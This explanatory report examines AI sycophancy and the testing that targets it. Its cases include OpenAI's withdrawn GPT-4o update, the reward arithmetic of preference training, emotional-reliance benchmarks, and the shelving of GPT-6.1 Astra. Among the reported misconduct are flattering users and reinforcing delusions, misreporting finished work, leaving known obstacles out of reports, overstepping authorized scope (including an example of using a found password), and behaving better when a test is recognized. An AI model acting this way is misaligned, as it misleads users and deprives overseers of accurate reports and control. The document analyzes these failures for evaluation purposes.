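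In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions to score replies. Ordinary preference training compares two replies to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Users usually give a thumbs-down because something went wrong, but they may give a thumbs-up just because the reply was pleasant. Lambert thinks training over-optimized the reward based on predicted ratings because it was easier to increase than the other rewards.

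It also matters who rates the answers. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their own poem is good has a reason to prefer a yes. This problem predates HH, since OpenAI had trained earlier GPT-4o updates on millions of side-by-side comparisons made by users, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

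*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formal analysis that helps explain how changes that each look safe can fail together. It studies the standard form of preference training, which rewards high-scoring replies but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting behavior. A number β sets how strongly training favors high-reward replies. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

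Consider a prompt for which every flattering reply scores d points more than every honest one. Their formula then reduces to:

odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(βd)

Training increases flattery if d is positive and reduces it if d is negative. As a made-up example, suppose the starting model flatters 10% of the time and β is 5. The main reward scores flattery one point lower than honesty. Engineers then make three changes, each of which raises d by 0.4 points.

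| Changes included | Flattery's advantage (d) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.07% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 0.6% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 3.9% |
| All three | +0.2 | 23% |

An engineer who tests one change finds that under 1% of replies are flattering, compared with 10% for the starting model. With all three changes, almost 25% are. The changes' small effects on the reward add up, so this can happen without any complicated interaction between them. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so outsiders can't check how closely HH followed this pattern.

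Real replies vary in quality, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can increase flattery when training optimizes hard enough for the reward, even if honest replies score better on average. A company that compared only the average scores would miss this risk. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so the penalty might not prevent a model from fueling anger or encouraging impulsive decisions, as HH also did.

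The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The new prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the problem, which fits his account but doesn't prove it, since a prompt can also suppress behavior that came from training.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

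OpenAI checked HH in four ways before launch. None of its formal tests for release measured sycophancy.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good | Supported it |
| Blocking safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Good enough to reach the A/B test | Did not stop it |
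| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly off | OpenAI overruled the concern |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it | Decided it |

The missing sycophancy test is hard to excuse as a lack of foresight. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

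The launch-blocking safety tests were poorly suited to catching flattery. A person who wants praise for a bad business plan isn't malicious, and ChatGPT's reply may contain nothing forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but high scores on those tests didn't rule out flattery in ordinary conversations.

Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal finding. In that case, OpenAI staff had identified the problem before launch, but no procedure required anyone to act on it.

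The A/B test was not fully independent of HH's training, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up ratings and also examines such ratings in A/B tests. Meta's Reels test and Kuaishou's test had the same weakness. Daily return was a separate measure, but flattery can raise it too.

Users could like HH in the test and still denounce it within a weekend because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 98% of them liked the update or didn't notice it and 2% hated it, ten million people had a reason to complain. The public also baited the model into absurd replies and posted the results, which people in an A/B test rarely do. This was closer to expert testing than to everyday use, and it led to the same verdict as Model Behavior's.

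### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI described GG as having more balanced behavior. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of those updates. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by reverting to a version before GG.

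Warnings came in March 2025, before HH existed, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe the chatbot as an echo chamber for some users throughout that spring and summer. HH was in general use for only about four days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted for months.

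Reddit posts suggest that the change began even earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. It identified recurring themes with software, labeled the posts by theme with a language model, and looked for changes in each theme's trend around twelve major model releases. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for mental health support began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The paper also presents a method for monitoring such trends as they happen. Applied to the old posts, this method would have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before HH.

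Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, and they post selectively, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how many users were attached to the chatbot. A rise after a launch also doesn't prove that the new model caused it. But even a rough public signal would have given OpenAI a reason to test for emotional attachment months before April.

The longer history of GPT-4o updates resembles engagement drift. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update that its experiments showed users tended to prefer, and admitted in the release notes that it could not yet describe exactly how the replies differed. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it reversed only the latest change, so the earlier ones remained.

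### Whether other checks would have stopped HH

A 12-month holdout that began with HH would have finished in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Early results would probably have encouraged the company, since HH had already done better on daily return. According to Mint, people involved in training GPT-4o said colleagues credited the model with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. The holdout might therefore have shown higher retention with HH throughout the year.

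A holdout could have been more useful for detecting the slow change since May 2024. If OpenAI had kept some users on the model that preceded GPT-4o and regularly asked both groups how much they depended on the chatbot, it might have seen a difference by the end of that year. It would have needed to ask the right question and include enough vulnerable users in the sample.

A guardrail on sycophancy could have worked within the A/B test, because sycophancy appears in the replies and doesn't take months to develop. OpenAI could have sampled one reply per user from each group, had trained raters or another model label the flattering ones, and compared the shares. If the share had risen from 5% to 10%, about 440 replies per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. A rise from 5% to 6% would have required about 8,300 per group for the same chance. Ash's developers later used a guardrail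 of this kind to exclude a prompt after two days of testing.

Such a guardrail can only catch sycophancy that its definition covers. A test that counts agreement with false statements might have passed a model that gets its facts right but praises every user excessively. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, raises this problem in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, asking what the tests would have shown even if OpenAI had run them. Using GG as the baseline is also a problem, because if the current version already flatters people, a rule that the next one be no worse allows the same level of flattery to continue. A fixed ceiling on the share of flattering replies would avoid this, but it could also have blocked GG and earlier updates whose other improvements OpenAI wanted.

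The simplest remedy was to give the expert testers a veto, since they had already noticed the problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* proposes this, arguing that OpenAI should at least have found out why HH felt off before launching it. Lambert explains that the company was reluctant because a release involves hundreds of measurements, models often feel slightly strange, and researchers are used to trusting numbers over impressions.

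Their caution has some basis, because vetoes can produce many false alarms. If one candidate in twenty has a serious flaw, and testers object to 80% of flawed candidates and 10% of sound ones, only about 30% of their objections will be right. A permanent veto would then mostly block good versions. But OpenAI could have treated the objection as a reason to pause and investigate. Model Behavior's complaint was specific enough to test by giving HH and GG the same few hundred prompts and counting how often each one praised the user excessively or tried to prolong the conversation. This would have delayed the launch only briefly if the complaint was wrong, and spared hundreds of millions of people from the update if it was right.

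### The commitments of May 2, 2025

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced changes to its process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before every launch. Problems with hallucination (made-up information), deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even when the evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision.
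- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first commitment matters most because it changes which evidence can block a launch. Until then, OpenAI had used tests of misbehavior such as deception mainly to track progress, and good user metrics could outweigh testers' bad impressions. The new rule lets OpenAI stop a version like HH based on testers' concerns alone, but doesn't require it to. It also sets no limit on sycophancy and doesn't say who decides. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the rule as a partial veto but finds no promise that OpenAI won't overrule its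 testers again.

OpenAI also didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a training reward. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, considered it risky to include them at all. The company said in its first statement that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but didn't explain how it would measure this. If OpenAI counts returning users as satisfied, the new measure would reward dependence much as the old one did.

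Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had done what it promised. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI later reported that GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor.

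None of the commitments concerned the company's goals for growth. Lambert regards HH as an error in training and evaluation, and reports that people who shape model behavior at leading laboratories weren't thinking about retention. That is compatible with the interviews by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in which it was the product team that tracked whether users returned each day. The company could have selected a more habit-forming chatbot even if the engineers who trained HH didn't want one. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

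OpenAI also continued to find some problems only after release. On June 6, 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. Engineers had meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

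## Sycophancy and emotional-reliance tests at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. By October 2025 it had also decided to test every new model for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot. Anthropic runs similar tests on Claude. Both companies' recent models do much better on these tests than their models from early and mid-2025. But neither company appears to have published a passing score, and there is no public evidence that either has delayed a launch because of these tests.

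### From a difficult conversation to a score

OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about three of these, too few to compare two models, so the company deliberately collects difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that staff first write a detailed guide to each problem, describing the warning signs and the replies they want. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

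Staff then assemble more than 1,000 conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly. In the simplest kind of test, the new model writes only the next reply in a fixed conversation. A second language model, the grader, checks each reply for violations of OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI called "not_unsafe", is the share of replies in which the grader finds none.

A reply can be "not unsafe" without being good. Suppose a woman writes that she has stopped seeing her friends because ChatGPT understands her better. A reply saying that she doesn't need friends would fail, but one that ignores the remark and suggests a recipe might pass.

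OpenAI's example of a good answer has a similar weakness. A user says they like talking to AI more than to people. The model answers that human connection matters and that it doesn't want to replace that connection, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objects that this question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. In an A/B test, the user's reply would count as engagement.

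More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with this work. They wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the approach. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians shared a standard but often applied it differently. A score of 97% from an automated grader measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, including on points where clinicians disagree, so it can't mean that clinicians would approve of 97% of the replies.

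### The October 2025 comparison

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August 15. (A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests.)

| Test | Replies that broke policy, August 15 version | Replies that broke policy, October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% |
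| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |

The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version. When the company ran them later, this version broke OpenAI's policy in about half of the difficult conversations about reliance and nearly three-quarters of those involving delusions or mania.

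The size of the improvement depends on who measured it and how. Violations fell by 95% on the reliance test. OpenAI estimates that replies that did not meet its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real ChatGPT traffic. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies about reliance found 42% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure has a different baseline, so it can't be compared directly with the others. But 42% is a modest gain over GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattery.

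The automated test may exaggerate progress because OpenAI built it from older models' failures. If two models each mishandled one conversation in a hundred, but not the same ones, a test made only from the first model's failures would give the first a terrible score and the second a nearly perfect one, even though users would be equally safe with either. Results also improved in real traffic, which suggests that the way the test was built doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

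OpenAI also uses the same guides to train and score its models, much as Meta used one survey to train and judge its Reels ranking. The estimate from real traffic depends on those guides too. The clinicians are a more independent check, although some of them had written ideal answers for the project.

Rare cases are hard to count in real traffic. Suppose 300 out of a million messages show emotional attachment, and software finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. It would correctly flag 270 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000, so almost four in five flagged messages would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

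OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people. In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety testing for future models.

### Simulated users and falling scores

Dependence can develop over dozens of exchanges, so a test of one reply may miss it. OpenAI's newer "dynamic" tests use simulated users, who respond to whatever the chatbot writes and are designed to draw out bad answers. A grader checks each of the chatbot's replies, and the score is the share that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports these scores for several generations of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in July 2026.

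| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.857 | 0.753 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 0.991 | 0.856 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three tests. Violations rose from 1.5% to 8.5% of replies about emotional reliance, and from 1.5% to 18% of replies about mental health. OpenAI does not explain the increases alongside the scores. It tested recent snapshots of the older models, so GPT-5.5's results at launch may have differed.

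GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in conversations about reliance, but its rate of violations was three times that of GPT-5.4. A company that compared each model only with the one before it could therefore report progress on reliance, even though GPT-5.4 did better. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the lowest score in the table on self-harm.

Scores per reply also make long conversations look safer than they are. If a conversation has 20 replies and each independently has a 95.3% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.953²⁰, or about 38%. Under these assumptions, 62% of GPT-5.6 Sol's test conversations about reliance would contain at least one violation, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but a count of failed conversations would still be easier to interpret than a score per reply.

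OpenAI also forecasts how a model will behave with ordinary users. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results. OpenAI used this method to predict that mental health replies breaking the rules would fall by roughly 40% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.03% to 0.02%. In the simulated conversations, which were more difficult, violations fell by 95% between the same two models. Those conversations were useful for finding weaknesses, but the drop was much larger than OpenAI expected in everyday use.

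The forecast doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply, or whether they would have become more dependent over the next hour of conversation, because the new model rewrites only the last reply.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three dynamic tests. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models complied in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The 86% figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the earlier model may have been GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only three months old.

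GPT-6 also has separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the teenage tests, including emotional reliance. These scores are harder to trust if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and Astra's reasoning suggests it recognizes tests more often than earlier models did.

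### Anthropic's tests and real conversations

Anthropic's results for its Claude 4 models show how much the form of a test can affect the score. When Claude Opus 4.1 answered single messages about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 97.2% of its replies appropriate. The figure was 56% in conversations with several turns, and 36% when the model continued real conversations that older models had begun. Claude Opus 4.5, the successor to Opus 4.1, scored 98.6%, 86% and 91% on the same three tests.

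The two models scored almost the same on the single-message test, but one was far better at recovering a conversation that had already gone wrong. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot is likely to be in the middle of such a conversation. A company that used only single-message tests could have concluded that there was little left to improve.

Anthropic tests for sycophancy with automated audits in which one model plays a user and another grades the conversation. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions.

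Progress on well-being has been less clear in the Claude 5 series. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July, as comparable to Opus 4.8.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site, and said it was working on a fix in training for later models. The poor results led Anthropic to change the product but not to stop the release. The new prompt doesn't apply when people use the models through another company's app, so they don't get the same protection unless that company adds similar instructions.

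Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

These rates are more informative about everyday use than the share of failures on a test designed to be hard. They also show how a single limit for all subjects could hide a high rate of sycophancy in one of them. If Anthropic allowed sycophancy in up to 10% of guidance conversations, Claude would pass, although it flattered or too readily agreed with one in four people who asked about a relationship. These people often describe only one side of a quarrel, and a chatbot that just agrees can make the quarrel worse. A separate limit for each subject would detect the high rate in conversations about relationships.

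A study of real conversations examines a model that people are already using, so it can't block that model's release, but a company can use the results to decide what to test next. Anthropic could, for example, turn the subjects with the highest rates into a test that the next version of Claude has to pass before release.

### Independent tests and MentalHealthBench

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a much broader comparison than either company's. It had 157 simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases, talk with 77 model variants from several developers. The users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated graders looked in the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

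In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results are independent support for the companies' reports of progress, since Transluce used its own simulated users and grading rules. However, it tested the older models through their developer interfaces because they were no longer available in the consumer apps where most people had used them.

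Recent models still had trouble when a dangerous request looked like an ordinary task. Some helped with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* reported a similar weakness in May 2026, based on tests by the company Mpathic. Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

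Transluce also found that models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through developer interfaces, apart from the apps' banners pointing to sources of help. Most researchers test through developer interfaces, so their results may give a reasonable picture of what the public sees.

Transluce was not entirely independent of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic, and both companies and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access. Transluce published its transcripts, so others can check its grading, and a template of its legal agreements. But it cannot block a release, and some of the models it tested had been on the market for two years.

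None of these tests shows whether simulated users resemble real ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests of mental health chatbots use small sets of simulations whose relationship to real usage is unknown. Several of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has an interest in the answer. But their objection fits OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI reported a 95% improvement with simulated users but forecast a 40% improvement in real conversations.

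OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about more ordinary conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% involve no acute problem, 18.2% a severe one and 28.3% an emergency.

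For each conversation, two psychologists or psychiatrists independently wrote criteria for a good reply, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. A reply to the woman who has stopped seeing her friends might earn 8 points for asking what changed and lose 6 for promising always to be there for her. Under the older score, it would have either passed or failed. The new method can also penalize the reply that suggests a recipe, because it earns no points for helping.

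More than 80 specialists from 22 countries contributed to the test. Models still had difficulty asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results. A grader may miss the same problems as the models it scores, especially when the same company trained both.

A single average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test. More than a quarter of the 332 are about postpartum depression, but only 0.9%, or about three conversations, are about psychosis. A model could mishandle all three with almost no effect on its overall score.

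### Whether a failure stops a release

Under a promise it made in May 2025, OpenAI can block a launch over a model's personality. It later decided to include emotional reliance in its baseline testing, without specifying how bad a result must be to stop a release.

| Test | Published pass mark | What is known about the response to bad results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed conversations | None | OpenAI tested the August GPT-5 only after launch, and replaced it after seven weeks |
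| OpenAI, simulated users | None | No known delay, although GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic, well-being tests | None | Anthropic released Fable 5 and changed its system prompt |
| Anthropic, real conversations | None | The study covers models already in use |
| MentalHealthBench | None | OpenAI reports scores |
| Transluce | None | Transluce reports scores and can't block a release |

OpenAI may have internal limits. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that the model still met its "safety bar" in that area, but didn't say what the bar was. OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds for biology, such as 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A model that exceeds them may need stronger safeguards.

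A pass mark for emotional reliance could work like Spotify's guardrail. Suppose OpenAI released a model only if it could rule out a drop of more than two percentage points from the best earlier model's score. GPT-5.5 scored seven points below GPT-5.4. If each score came from 1,000 independent replies, the margin of error on that difference would be about two points, so GPT-5.5 would clearly fail. GPT-5.6 Sol would also fail, because it scored 3.2 points below GPT-5.4.

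A permanent passing score would have drawbacks. OpenAI replaces its tests when models approach a perfect score, and 0.95 on an easy test may be worse than 0.85 on a hard one. Developers who know the passing score may also train their models to pass the test without improving much elsewhere. OpenAI already runs the old and new models on the same conversations, so it could avoid the first problem by publishing the largest decline it will accept. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* suggests another remedy, comparing models with human experts. If clinicians' own replies scored 0.96 on a test, people would have a better idea of what 0.915 means.

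OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after behavior tests, but the reported problems were deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

### Return visits and the pressure to grow

The companies run these tests while trying to attract more users. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said the company also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

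OpenAI has a reasonable case for measuring whether people return rather than how long they stay. Someone who gets useless answers about a lab report has little reason to ask again, while someone who gets a clear explanation in two minutes may return with the next report. Under a time-spent metric, that quick answer would score poorly. OpenAI also argues that people who find ChatGPT helpful will keep paying for a subscription, which gives it a reason to serve them well over the long term. The holdouts at Facebook and YouTube support part of this argument, since people eventually used those services less when the content disappointed them.

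Counting return visits can't distinguish usefulness from dependence. An accountant who opens ChatGPT every morning to check formulas counts as one daily user, and so does a man who opens it every night because he no longer sees his friends.

Preventing the most serious cases of emotional reliance need not slow OpenAI's growth much. If everyone who shows signs of heightened attachment stopped using ChatGPT, it would lose about 0.15% of its weekly users. A warmer tone is a harder problem because it affects nearly everyone. A model could praise hundreds of millions of people a little too much without violating the policy on emotional reliance.

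OpenAI faced this problem within days of its August statement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent employees the message that linked to the goal of increasing daily active users by 5%.

OpenAI therefore had a numerical growth target with a deadline in the same month that it published its new reliance scores without a pass mark. A manager could tell exactly when growth had fallen short, but outsiders couldn't tell when a reliance score was too low. This doesn't prove that the company weakened a test or ignored a result to meet the target. Platformer saw a broader conflict in OpenAI trying to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while making everyone more dependent on ChatGPT for work, entertainment and browsing.

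OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, even though many people loved the model and employees had credited it with large increases in daily use. The decision is evidence that OpenAI did not always put growth first. The company also had legal reasons to retire the model, as people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attributed to it, according to Digital Trends.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o almost four months after publication of the clinicians' comparison, in which the model did substantially worse than the new GPT-5. During that time, OpenAI redirected sensitive conversations from older models to safer ones, but this protected users only when its software recognized the danger. A test that blocks new releases would not have removed GPT-4o, because it was already in use. OpenAI would have needed a second rule requiring it to withdraw or restrict any existing model that failed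 the current tests.

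## GPT-6.1 Astra, a release stopped by behavior tests

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. It was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing long tasks and at writing, but it did worse on tests of honesty and of staying within what the user had authorized. OpenAI decided that these failures outweighed the gains.

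### What the tests found

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on September 28 after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reprints the article. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second area "scope authorization."

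Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a booking system, and the model can't check its repair because it has no access to the database. If it finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to get in, it has exceeded its scope. If it reports that the repair works without checking it, it has deceived the programmer.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, adds little independent evidence because OpenAI had not yet answered Reuters' questions. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

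OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the limit it missed. We know only that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model people were using in the summer.

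The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, viewed GPT-6 Astra differently. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* reports that the institute found the model strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If the institute is right, requiring a new model to be no worse than GPT-6 Astra would set a fairly low bar.

### Finishing a task or stopping to ask

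GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what Jain called "model laziness". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains this as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and staying within scope. A model that always finds a way around obstacles will sometimes do things the user would have forbidden, but stopping at every obstacle would make it safe and not very useful.

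A made-up example shows why improving one can worsen the other. An agent meets 100 obstacles and estimates how likely the user is to approve a workaround for each. It puts the chance at 95% for 40 of them, 75% for another 40 and 30% for the last 20. If its estimates are accurate, users would approve 74 workarounds and object to 26.

| When the agent goes ahead | Workarounds the user would forbid | Needless stops |
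|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 74 |
| If at least 95% sure | 2 | 36 |
| If at least 75% sure | 12 | 6 |
| Always | 26 | 0 |

If training moves the agent from the second rule to the third, needless stops fall from 36 to 6, but forbidden workarounds rise from 2 to 12. The agent has become bolder without judging any better what the user wants. A company that tested only for laziness would see a big improvement and approve the change. Testing only for scope could leave the company with an agent that never finishes anything difficult.

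Better judgment would improve both figures, and so would less disruptive ways of asking questions. OpenAI's advice to developers using the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, includes both approaches. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to proceed on reasonable assumptions if it can reverse them, to state those assumptions, and to check with the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Developers can also let the model ask a question while it continues with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

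The trade-off does not explain the dishonesty, because an agent can tell the user truthfully what it did whether it pushes ahead or gives up. Training could still have produced both faults together, for instance by rewarding the model for appearing to have finished, but OpenAI has not said what caused them.

### What happened to the model

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model (the model before the later training that shapes how it acts) for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. Canceling Astra's release did not affect the rest of the GPT-6.1 family. OpenAI sold a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Sol, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

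GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as people intend, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

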